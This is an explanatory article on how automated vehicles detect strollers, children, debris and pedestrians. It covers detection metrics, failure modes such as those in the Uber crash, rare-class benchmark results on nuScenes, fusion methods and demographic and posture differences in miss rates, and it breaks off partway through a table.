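# How reliably automated vehicles detect strollers, debris and pedestrians, and why no detector finds everything

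## How does an automated vehicle detect things, and what counts as a miss?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does the driving for all or part of a trip. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had covered more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Before the software can decide where to go, it has to work out what is on the road, which engineers call perception. Object detection is the part of perception that locates and names individual things, such as a car, a cyclist or a stroller. Detectors sometimes fail to find things that are there, and how often they do so depends heavily on what counts as a miss.

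### From sensor to brake

An automated car typically carries three kinds of sensor. Its cameras record colour and detail, which the software needs to read signs and tell kinds of object apart. Its lidar measures distance and shape by timing reflected laser pulses. Its radar measures speed and keeps working in the rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view. If a parent pushes a stroller across the street 35 metres ahead, the car's computer receives the stroller as a patch of pixels, a small cluster of points in space and a radar echo.

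The detector is a neural network that turns these signals into a list of boxes. Developers train it on recordings in which people have marked the objects by hand. Each box has a position, a size, a class name and a confidence score, so the stroller might be listed as "stroller, 0.62". The score looks like a probability, but it may not match how often the detector is right. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives the example of a detector that reports a pedestrian with 80% to 90% confidence in a group of cases where a pedestrian is present only 70% of the time. Developers also have to choose a confidence threshold, the score above which the car acts on a detection. The software would keep the stroller's box at a threshold of 0.5 but discard it at 0.7.

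The detector processes one frame (a single camera image or lidar sweep) at a time. A tracker then links detections across frames, so that the stroller in this frame and the stroller in the last one become a single object with a speed and a direction. Trackers also keep objects that the detector misses for a few frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analysed a system whose lidar detector ran at 10 frames per second and whose tracker dropped an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so a stroller that went undetected for half a second would have stayed on the list.

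The software uses the tracked list to predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds, then picks a path and a speed, and brakes if it must. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Salay and colleagues assumed a top speed of 40 km/h and a comfortable braking rate of 2.01 m/s², which gives about 31 metres, and added 4 metres of clearance to reach our 35 metres. At its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², their vehicle needed about 22 metres. Most cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) takes 10 m/s² as the limit of emergency braking, which shortens the distance to about 6 metres, not counting reaction time. If a stroller is first added to the list when it is already closer than the stopping distance, braking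 alone cannot stop the car in time.

Not every vehicle works through these steps separately. In an end-to-end design, developers train one network to turn sensor signals into a path, or directly into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this design is attractive because separately built parts work together poorly. A perception module, for example, may score well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) reports that some end-to-end models have no perception step, while others still learn object detection as a side task. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these two types action-only and perception-action models.

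Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, and that Waymo told Axios the pure version does not meet its safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but outputs explicit objects as an intermediate step, and a separate layer of software that checks every path the model proposes. An action-only model must also respond to the stroller, but it produces no box to compare with a human label, so a tester can only watch whether the car slows down.

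### Recall, precision and average precision

When a system outputs boxes, testers compare them with the human labels. Suppose a set of test recordings contains 200 strollers, and the detector issues 300 stroller reports, of which 150 are correct. Recall is the share of the strollers present that the detector correctly reported, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%, or 50 strollers with no correct report. Precision is the share of the reports that were correct, here 150 out of 300, or 50%. Some of the 150 wrong reports are false alarms with nothing there. Others mislabel a real object, as when a system mistakes a dumpster for a parked car, an example from the self-driving truck company Aurora (2021).

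Whether a detection counts as correct depends on the rule used to match reports to real objects. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) sets out a common rule, which divides the area where the reported box and the human-drawn box overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts the match if the ratio exceeds 0.5. Each real object can match only one report. Other benchmarks use the distance between the centres of the two boxes, with a cut-off of, for example, 2 metres. With that cut-off, a report that places the stroller 3 metres from its true position counts as both a miss and a wrong report, even though a car might well have braked for it.

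These figures apply to one confidence threshold. The table below gives invented numbers for the same detector at four thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | Stroller reports | Correct reports | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 90 | 45% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 900 | 180 | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 3,800 | 190 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

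Lowering the detection threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds 30 more strollers but adds 570 wrong reports. Lowering it another step finds 10 more strollers and adds 2,890 wrong reports. A car that braked for every wrong report would be unusable, and dangerous with traffic behind it, so this trade-off limits how much a detector can find.

Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. One standard way to compute the area, which *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes along with its pitfalls, is to take each gain in recall, multiply it by the precision at that threshold, and add up the results. For the four rows above:

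0.45 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.59

So the AP is about 59. A real benchmark would use every distinct score the detector gave, which makes the curve much finer. Recall, the share of strollers the detector finds, runs from 45% to 95% in the table and is not 59% at any of the four settings. An AP of 59 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 59% of strollers.

Two detectors with the same AP can miss very different shares of strollers. A detector that finds 59% of strollers with no false reports, but misses the other 41% at every threshold, has an AP of 59. A detector that can find every stroller, but has 59% precision at every point on the curve, also has an AP of 59. Oksuz and colleagues show the same thing with three detectors that have identical AP but very different curves.

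AP also depends only on the order of the scores. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that shrinking all the scores towards zero while keeping their ranking leaves AP unchanged, and that AP does not show which threshold to use. A detector's AP for strollers therefore does not give its miss rate on the road. AP is still a reasonable way to rank detectors, and benchmark results for rare objects are mostly AP scores.

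### Four failures that go by one name

"The car did not detect her" can describe four different failures, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest kind of miss is an object that the detector doesn't report at all. In recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, Kaul and colleagues found a real vehicle in the recording car's own lane that had no matching box from BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, for about 16 seconds. BEVFusion was not driving the car. When there is no matching box, the detector may still have reported the object but put its box in the wrong place, and Hoss and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between missing an object and misplacing it.

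Detecting an object but misclassifying it can be just as bad as missing it. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her roughly six seconds before the impact and lidar soon after, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and for five seconds it switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

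The same crash is an example of late detection. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer brake in time. Herzberg would still count as found in a test that measured only whether the system ever registered an object there.

In the last kind of failure, the vehicle detects a hazard correctly but responds wrongly. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars that detected possibly impassable flooding in a lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. A detector that missed fewer hazards would not have prevented this failure.

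Some failures are hard to classify as either a missed detection or a bad decision. In an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, the perception system had given poles a low "damage score", so the car perceived the pole but misjudged what hitting it would do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, Waymo cites both a failure to recognise the zone and a wrong choice about which hazard to avoid.

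### Misses per frame, per object and per encounter

A miss rate can be counted per frame or per object. Suppose 100 strollers each stay in view for 100 frames. If the detector misses each stroller in five scattered frames, the tracker fills the gaps and no harm follows. If it detects 95 strollers in every frame, it may still miss the other five entirely. The miss rate per frame is 5% in both cases, but the share of strollers never detected is zero in the first case and 5% in the second. Researchers who study tracking use a similar per-object count. They call an object "mostly tracked" if the system follows it for more than 80% of the time it is present, and "mostly lost" if the system follows it for less than 20%.

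Most missed objects are also far from the car's path. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers a detector's recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul and colleagues point out. On two public datasets, they found that 65% to 93% of perception errors, including false alarms, fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They chose those thresholds by judgement and do not offer their metrics as a substitute for testing the whole vehicle. More worryingly, a detector can score well while missing the one vehicle that is about to hit the car. In one such scenario in *EPSM* (2025), the F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout.

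For safety, the natural unit is the encounter: one occasion on which the vehicle would hit something if it did not detect it. The miss that counts is then a hazardous miss, one that lasts long enough, and happens close enough, to leave no time to avoid the collision. Salay and colleagues worked out how to get from frames to encounters for one simple case, a stopped car ahead. Their tracker lost the car after nine missed frames, and a further five frames without braking could make a crash unavoidable, so they took 14 missed frames as the danger line, out of at most 55 frames in the approach. If p is the miss rate per frame and the misses are independent of one another, the chance of crossing that line is at most

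Σ (k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to pick k frames out of 55. Their detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error, they used 6.7% and 11% instead, and arrived at a hazardous miss in about 1 encounter in 10,000. Most of that figure comes from the crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 frames.

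The weak point, acknowledged in the paper, is the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. If the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too, because the car still looks unusual. In the extreme case, the miss rate per encounter is the same as the miss rate per frame, around 1 in 15 or 1 in 20, instead of several hundred times lower. Strollers, which are rare in training data, are plausibly more like the unusual car than a typical one.

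### The long tail

Engineers call the source of this trouble the long tail, meaning the many objects and situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of oddity and a car meets each once in 10 million miles. It then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but a training set drawn from a million miles of driving will lack most of them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares learning from such a set to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. He notes that the sample would probably not contain a jackpot, the result that matters most.

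An object can be rare in more than one way. A stroller belongs to a rare class, which the detector has a label for but few labelled examples to learn from. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat is a rare appearance of a very common class. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. This second kind of rarity is relative to the training data, so an ordinary winter coat is rare for a detector trained only on summer data.

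A car can also mishandle a rare combination of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. A detector can correctly identify the person, the pole and the sign in both scenes, and the car can still do the wrong thing.

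An unknown object is one whose type is not on the detector's list. Aurora's examples include trailers stacked with antique furniture and boxes that fall off a truck. Ordinary benchmarks don't label such objects, so a detector can miss one without lowering its measured recall.

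## How well do detectors find strollers, children and debris in benchmark tests?

A few public datasets label strollers, children and debris, so researchers can measure how well a detector handles them. The main one is nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. In a comparison on nuScenes updated in 2026, the best method had an average precision (AP) of 89 for adults, 32 for children and 11 for debris. Part of that gap comes from objects that the detector located but misclassified, which is usually less dangerous than missing them.

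### What the standard benchmark leaves out

The standard nuScenes benchmark scores detectors on 10 classes. It excludes strollers and debris, and it merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into a single "pedestrian" class. Adults outnumber children in the dataset by at least ten to one, so the pedestrian score mostly reflects how well a detector finds adults. One method scores 89.9 AP on the merged class and 32.1 on children alone. Two other well-known datasets, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, can't be used to score strollers, children or debris separately because they label only three common classes.

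In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses that the standard benchmark didn't show. They retrained CenterPoint, then a leading lidar detector, on all 18 of the classes they considered usable. It scored 0.1 AP for children and 0.1 for strollers. Those scores are now out of date, and they were partly a result of CenterPoint's design. CenterPoint sorted classes into groups of similar size and shape and gave each group its own output layers, which worked much better for 10 classes than for 18. Putting all the classes in one group raised the stroller score to 4.3. Also training the network to predict broader categories, so that it learned a stroller both as a stroller and as an object, raised it to 8.7. The score for children stayed at 0.1 after both changes.

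The same group continued this work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), which now covers detectors published up to 2026. The paper sorts the 18 classes by number of labelled examples. Five common classes have more than 50,000 each, seven medium classes have between 5,000 and 50,000, and six rare classes have fewer than 5,000. The most common class has 1,670 times as many examples as the least common.

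The testers count a detection as correct if its class is right and its centre is close enough to the real object's centre. They compute AP four times, with distance cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and average the results. Imprecise positions therefore lower the score. A detector that found every stroller and raised no false alarms, but placed each stroller 1.5 metres from its true position, would score zero at the two tighter cut-offs and 100 at the other two, for an AP of 50. The test covers vehicles up to 50 metres away, pedestrians up to 40 metres and movable objects such as debris up to 30 metres. The usual score for a group of classes is the mean of their APs, or mAP.

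### Scores by class

The table compares the best method, which combines a lidar detector with a camera detector, to two older designs that feed data from both sensors into one network.

| Class | Labelled examples | DeepInteraction (2022) | CMT (2023) | Late fusion (best method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Many | 85.9 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Car | Many | 84.9 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Bicycle | Medium | 63.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
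| Construction worker | Medium | 30.7 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Stroller | Few | 30.9 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Personal mobility (such as scooters) | Few | 2.5 | 4.1 | 42.3 |
| Child | Few | 6.0 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | Few | 1.5 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Police officer | Few | 0.0 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Debris | Few | 6.8 | 4.6 | 11.4 |

All three detectors do about equally well on the common classes of adults and cars, but on strollers they score 30.9, 0.9 and 45.4.

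Using a newer network is not enough to detect rare classes well. CCF, a camera-and-lidar detector presented in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, scores 79.8 mAP on the common classes, close to the best method's 80.7. On the rare classes it scores 9.2, while the best method scores 29.2. Ma and colleagues retrained CCF on the 18 classes themselves, and its developers might have achieved higher scores. But Ma and colleagues tested seven detectors of this general kind, and none scored above 12.8 on the rare classes.

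The number of examples doesn't fully explain the scores, since those for the rare classes alone range from 11 to 45. Debris is hard because it has no typical shape. In *SemLT3D*, Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) give ladders and fallen cargo as examples. They also point out that a police officer in a reflective vest can look just like a construction worker. Ma and colleagues suspect that perspective makes children difficult, because a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult further away.

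The best method's score for children falls from 37.0 AP within 30 metres to 1.5 beyond that distance. Its score for adults falls less, from 90.2 to 63.9. A car at 40 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop comfortably, so the detector is weakest where the car would ideally start to brake. The stroller score hardly changes with distance (42.0 and 40.5), which is surprising and may only reflect how few strollers the dataset contains.

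### How late fusion works

Most detectors that use both lidar and cameras merge the two signals inside one network. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor, then combines their lists of boxes. Ma and colleagues use CenterPoint for the lidar and Co-DINO, a 2D image detector, for the cameras.

Suppose a stroller is 20 metres ahead. CenterPoint puts a lidar box in the right place but labels it an adult, because a small cluster of points contains little information about what the object is. Co-DINO draws a rectangle around the stroller in the camera image and labels it correctly, but doesn't measure its distance. The software uses the known positions of the two sensors to project the lidar box onto the camera image, then checks how much the box and the rectangle overlap. If they overlap enough, it treats them as the same object.

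What happens next depends on whether the two detectors agree. Here they disagree about the class, so the software keeps the lidar's position and takes the name and the confidence score from the camera. The result is a stroller, correctly placed. If both had said "stroller", the software would have combined their scores:

fused score ∝ (camera score × lidar score) / prior

The prior is how likely a stroller is before anyone looks at the sensor data. In an invented example, the camera score is 0.6, the lidar score is 0.3 and the prior is 0.1. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.8 for "stroller" and 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.31 for "not a stroller". Scaled to add up to one, these give a fused score of about 0.85 for "stroller". This is higher than either detector's score because both scores are above the prior, so each makes a stroller more likely. The result holds only if the two detectors make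 their errors independently for a given class, and Ma and colleagues say this assumption need not hold exactly.

The two scores must also be comparable before the software multiplies them. Lidar detectors tend to give scores that are too low, so the software rescales each detector's scores using a separate constant for each class.

If only the lidar detector finds an object, the software keeps the box but lowers its confidence, using a weight of 0.4. If only the camera detector finds one, the software discards the box, on the grounds that lidar detectors rarely miss real objects. Ma and colleagues show that the combined system therefore loses heavily hidden cars that Co-DINO found and CenterPoint did not.

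Late fusion helps mainly because it adds an image detector that is much better at classifying objects. Even people have trouble finding a stroller in lidar data. Image detectors can also learn from very large collections of pictures, since drawing a rectangle on a photo takes far less work than fitting a box in three dimensions. On the rare classes, the lidar detector CenterPoint scores 4.3 mAP on its own. Adding the image detector Co-DINO raises this to 16.9, and training Co-DINO on more images raises it to 23.5. Rescaling the scores brings it to 27.1, and combining them with the formula brings it to 29.2. The two sets of detections also have to be matched in the image. When the researchers placed Co-DINO's rectangles in three dimensions first and matched them there, the rare-class score was only 9.3, because errors in distance spoiled the matches.

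The method requires exact measurements of the camera's position and angle relative to the lidar. Random errors of around one degree in that angle reduce mAP over all 18 classes from 57.0 to 54.3, and errors of around four degrees reduce it to 51.3. CMT, which merges the signals inside the network, loses about three points over the same range, but starts from a lower score of 44.4.

### Wrong names and real misses

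A score of 32 for children could mean that the detector misses most of them, or that it detects nearly all of them but labels many as adults. To help distinguish these possibilities, Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with rectangles that people had drawn, which is equivalent to using a camera detector that makes no mistakes. The rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6, while the common-class score rose only from 80.7 to 85.9.

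With the same lidar boxes, better information from the camera would recover 44 of the 71 points that the method loses on rare classes, so recognising objects is the main bottleneck. Correcting wrong names doesn't account for all of that gain, because perfect rectangles also expose the lidar's false alarms, which match nothing in the image and get marked down. The 26 points still missing must come largely from objects that CenterPoint, the lidar detector, missed or put in the wrong place.

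Recall figures also suggest that CenterPoint located most of the children but labelled them as something else. Its AP for children is 0.1, but its average recall for the pedestrian group is 95.5% if the exact class doesn't matter, so that a child reported as an adult counts as found. Measured the same way, its average recall is 90.7% for movable objects and 85.5% for vehicles.

The 95.5% recall for pedestrians probably includes boxes with very low scores, so it shouldn't be read as the share of pedestrians that a car would notice. Ma and colleagues give no confidence threshold or number of false alarms for these figures. They describe lidar detectors in general as having high recall and low precision, and they note that CenterPoint can output an almost unlimited number of boxes per frame, whereas CMT stops at 300. The detector in the earlier invented table also reached 95% recall, but 19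 out of 20 of its reports were wrong. Adults make up most of the pedestrian group, so recall for children could be well below 95.5% without lowering the average much.

Ma and colleagues also propose a version of AP that gives partial credit, based on a hierarchy of classes. "Child" and "adult" both fall under "pedestrian", and all classes fall under "object". Ordinary AP counts a false alarm when a detector labels an adult as a child. The first level of partial credit ignores such a report, so it neither helps nor hurts the score. The second level ignores wrong-class reports on any labelled object.

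| Class (late fusion) | Ordinary AP | Mix-ups with siblings ignored | Mix-ups with any class ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Construction worker | 63.9 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Stroller | 45.4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Child | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |

The score for children rises by more than 12 points at the first level and almost nothing at the second, so when the detector wrongly reports a child, it has often found another kind of pedestrian. The stroller score rises little at either level, so most of its shortfall must come from other errors, such as reports with no labelled object nearby, strollers reported in the wrong place and strollers never reported as strollers.

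The researchers introduced partial credit because detecting a child as an adult is better than not detecting the child, but the metric they defined doesn't reward this. It includes only reports of class "child", so it reduces the penalty for false reports of children but still counts a real child as missed if the detector labels the child an adult. This is why the original CenterPoint scores 0.1 for children at all three levels even though its recall for pedestrians as a group is so high. A safety engineer would learn more from the share of children detected as any kind of person at the threshold the car actually uses, which the paper does not report.

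The harm from a wrong label depends on how the car uses it. A car that mistakes a child for an adult will still brake for someone in its path, but it may predict the child's movements badly, as Uber's software predicted Elaine Herzberg's badly. Mistaking debris for a barrier is probably harmless if the car avoids both. Low AP on rare classes indicates weak recognition, but it overstates the danger to the extent that the car treats the confused classes alike.

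### Borrowing knowledge from the internet

If recognition is the bottleneck, one remedy is to use models already trained on many images of strollers. Yang, Tu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, used two such models in *FOMO-3D* (2026). The first, OWLv2, finds objects in an image from a written description and was trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. The second, Metric3Dv2, estimates the distance of every pixel in a single photo.

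FOMO-3D gets around the main weakness of late fusion by also proposing objects from the camera image. The researchers dispute that lidar detectors rarely miss anything, since a small or distant object may return only a few laser points. Their system takes each rectangle from OWLv2, places it in three dimensions using the estimated distances and any lidar points in that direction, and adds it to the lidar's list of proposals. A further network then compares all the proposals with the image and the lidar data and produces the final boxes.

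FOMO-3D scores 27.6 mAP on the rare classes of nuScenes, with 40.1 for strollers and 29.8 for children. An earlier version of late fusion scored 20.0 on the rare classes, and the updated version scores 29.2, slightly higher than FOMO-3D. Most of FOMO-3D's accuracy on these classes comes from OWLv2's training on internet data. When the team replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained only on driving images, the rare-class score dropped to 12.2.

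The camera's own proposals account for about 3 of the 27.6 points, so ignoring objects that only the camera detects makes fairly little difference on nuScenes, where the test stops at 50 metres or less. It matters more at long range. On Waabi's highway recordings, which extend to 230 metres, FOMO-3D raised the score for people from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7. Yang and colleagues also rebuilt late fusion for this test, and it scored 58.3, no better than lidar alone. They blame heavy traffic, in which vehicles hide one another and the software matches boxes to the wrong rectangles.

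FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings, or training a smaller, faster model to copy it. Vo and colleagues do something similar for cars without lidar. During training, their SemLT3D system learns to match how CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, classifies each object. SemLT3D processes about 29 frames per second, but the gain in accuracy is modest. Over all 18 nuScenes classes, it scores 29.6 mAP, compared with 27.0 for the detector it builds on and 57.0 for late fusion with lidar.

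### Getting more out of rare examples

The other obvious remedy is more examples of the rare classes, and results on Argoverse 2, a dataset with 26 classes, suggest that this works. CenterPoint alone scores 30.2 mAP on the rare classes there, compared with 3.5 on nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. Late fusion raises the score to 45.3, and CCF reaches 37.6. The two datasets have different classes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of extra examples.

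Showing the network the same rare examples more often is a cheaper substitute for collecting new ones. Peri and colleagues did this for most of the training period, then switched back to the natural mix, because a network that sees too many strollers in training later reports strollers that aren't there. CenterPoint's rare-class score rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but its common-class score fell from 77.1 to 73.8. *GA-EIRFS* (2026) proposes a new sampling method of this kind for lidar detectors. But repetition can't add variety, so a network trained on data with 50 different strollers still sees only those 50.

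A company with a large fleet can look for new examples, but it can't afford to have people label everything its cars record. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo worked on this problem in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). They looked for unusual members of a common class, such as oddly shaped vehicles or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Class labels don't help find these, because a flatbed trailer and a hatchback are both labelled "vehicle". Even with every label in the training set, their detector scored 90.0 AP on vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long but only 60.2 on longer ones.

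The method uses the detector's internal description of each object, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. A second model is trained to estimate how densely objects are packed in each region of the space of these descriptions. An object in a nearly empty region is unlike most of those the detector has processed, so a person labels it, while software labels the rest.

The researchers began with human labels for 10% of the recordings. The detector scored 43.6 on large vehicles when all the other labels were automatic. Having people label 3% of the remaining objects, chosen for rarity, raised the score to 57.1. Having them label 6% raised it to about 61, level with the detector trained on all the human labels.

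The researchers also found that adding rare objects to the training data helped more than adding objects the detector got wrong. In one comparison, they used the true labels to find the detector's errors and added those to the training data. The detector scored 34.1 on large vehicles, against 48.3 when they picked objects by rarity with the same budget. Many of the errors involved objects that were far away or mostly hidden, and more training data doesn't make those easier to see. Mining for rare objects improves the detector where training examples are scarce, but it can only find objects that some car has already recorded. The study tested the method on an existing dataset, so it didn't show how well the method would work on the much larger stream of data from a working fleet.

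### How far the scores apply to real cars

Reporting the rare-class scores to one decimal place overstates their precision. A class with fewer than 5,000 labelled examples may contain far fewer separate objects, because people labelled the same stroller in every selected frame where it appears. Only part of the dataset is set aside for testing, and Ma and colleagues do not say how many strollers or children that part contains. A few unusual scenes could shift a score by several points, so the difference between 29.2 for late fusion and 27.6 for FOMO-3D is too small to show which is better. The difference between 89 for adults and 32 for children is much too large for a few unusual scenes to explain.

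The late-fusion scores are probably somewhat too high. Ma and colleagues chose the rescaling constant and prior for each class to maximize AP on validation data, and they report results on the official validation set, which appears to contain the same recordings. The two steps that use these constants added 5.7 points to the rare-class score, which gives a rough idea of how much it could be inflated. The larger gains came before these steps, from adding the camera detector and training it on more images.

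These research models also weren't designed to drive a car. On the graphics processors that Ma and colleagues used, late fusion takes 360 milliseconds per frame with both detectors running at once, and a car at 40 km/h covers 4 metres in that time. The researchers say such methods must be optimised for real-time use before they can be deployed. They also note that detection is only one part of safety, and their scores leave out the tracker.

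The scores also don't measure how well a robotaxi on the road today detects strollers. nuScenes contains only about five and a half hours of driving, and a company whose cars have covered millions of miles can collect many more examples of strollers. The results for Argoverse 2 and for rare-example mining both suggest that these extra examples would improve the company's detectors. But a larger fleet also encounters stranger objects, and a public benchmark can't show how well a private detector handles them.

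## Which pedestrians are missed more often, and in what conditions?

AP for children on nuScenes is low partly because detectors confuse children with adults. Other researchers have tested detectors that put all people in one class, so a child reported as a "person" counts as found. These detectors still miss children far more often than adults. They also more often miss people who are standing still, are side-on to the car or have their legs hidden, and most of the detectors perform much worse in the dark.

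### Children and adults

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight camera-based detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, three recorded in Europe and one in the United States. Two people labelled the pedestrians as children or adults by appearance, which gave 591 children and 19,524 adults. The researchers matched the detectors' boxes to pedestrians using the usual 50% overlap rule.

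Measured per frame, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. In 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Even the better detectors missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, the worst of the eight, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Li and colleagues could not count false alarms separately for each group, so some detectors may have low miss rates because they also report more people who aren't there.

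Children could be harder to detect because they are small in the image or because they are rare in the training data. Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they don't compare children with adults of the same height in the image, which would be a more direct test. To check whether the shortage of children affected their results, they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap between children and adults hardly changed. But they didn't change the detectors, so this check doesn't test the effect of having few children in the training data.

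A simulation gives better evidence that children are harder to detect because they are small. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, ran a detector called DETR on images from Carla, a driving simulator, changing the pedestrian while keeping the streets and weather the same. DETR detected child-sized pedestrians less well overall, but among pedestrians close to the car, its confidence was as high for the children it detected as for the adults. If the cause were too few children in its training data, the difference should have remained at close range. The comparison used only three pedestrian models for each body size and measured confidence only for successful detections, so it could not show whether DETR missed more of the nearby children.

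A child's smaller size alone could delay detection dangerously. If only height in the image mattered, a detector that first finds a 1.75-metre adult at 48 metres would first find a 1.1-metre child at 30 metres. *Zeus* (2020) describes a self-driving car, built by students for a competition, that didn't detect a child-sized dummy until it was within 15 metres. The team blamed the dummy's size and its position on the road, and lowered the car's speed to 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) to leave time to react. At 40 km/h, the car would have needed about 22 metres to stop, even with the hardest braking that Salay and colleagues assumed.

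### Skin tone and sex

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. On the American dataset, which had 789 pedestrians with dark skin and 2,724 with light skin, Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 29.7% for dark-skinned people and 30.2% for light-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points, and none missed dark-skinned people significantly more often. The first version of their paper was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, and Pathiraja and colleagues cite that version as evidence that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often.

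Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR on FACET, a dataset of about 50,000 labelled people with skin tone marked on a ten-point scale. On the full dataset, DETR found light-skinned people more reliably, but when the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it had higher recall for dark-skinned people. Because the gap reversed when the selection of images changed, it may come from who else is in the picture, the lighting or the clothing. In the simulator, skin tone made little difference, but the simulated pedestrians showed only their faces and hands, and there was just one model for each skin tone.

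Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed male and female pedestrians at almost the same rate by day, 17.2% and 17.3%. At night, the detectors missed 33.2% of males and 36.6% of females, a difference that was significant for six of the eight detectors. The researchers don't explain the night-time gap, but differences in clothing or in height in the image are possible causes.

### Posture, carried objects and hidden legs

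In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied posture instead of demographic groups. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each person's body, such as the knees and wrists, and records whether each is visible. The researchers used these marks to work out whether a person's legs were together and their elbows bent. The table gives the average difference in miss rate per frame at a confidence threshold of 0.25, at which the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians overall.

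| Missed more often | Compared with | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or knees bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | At least one elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing the car | 3.0 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing away | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
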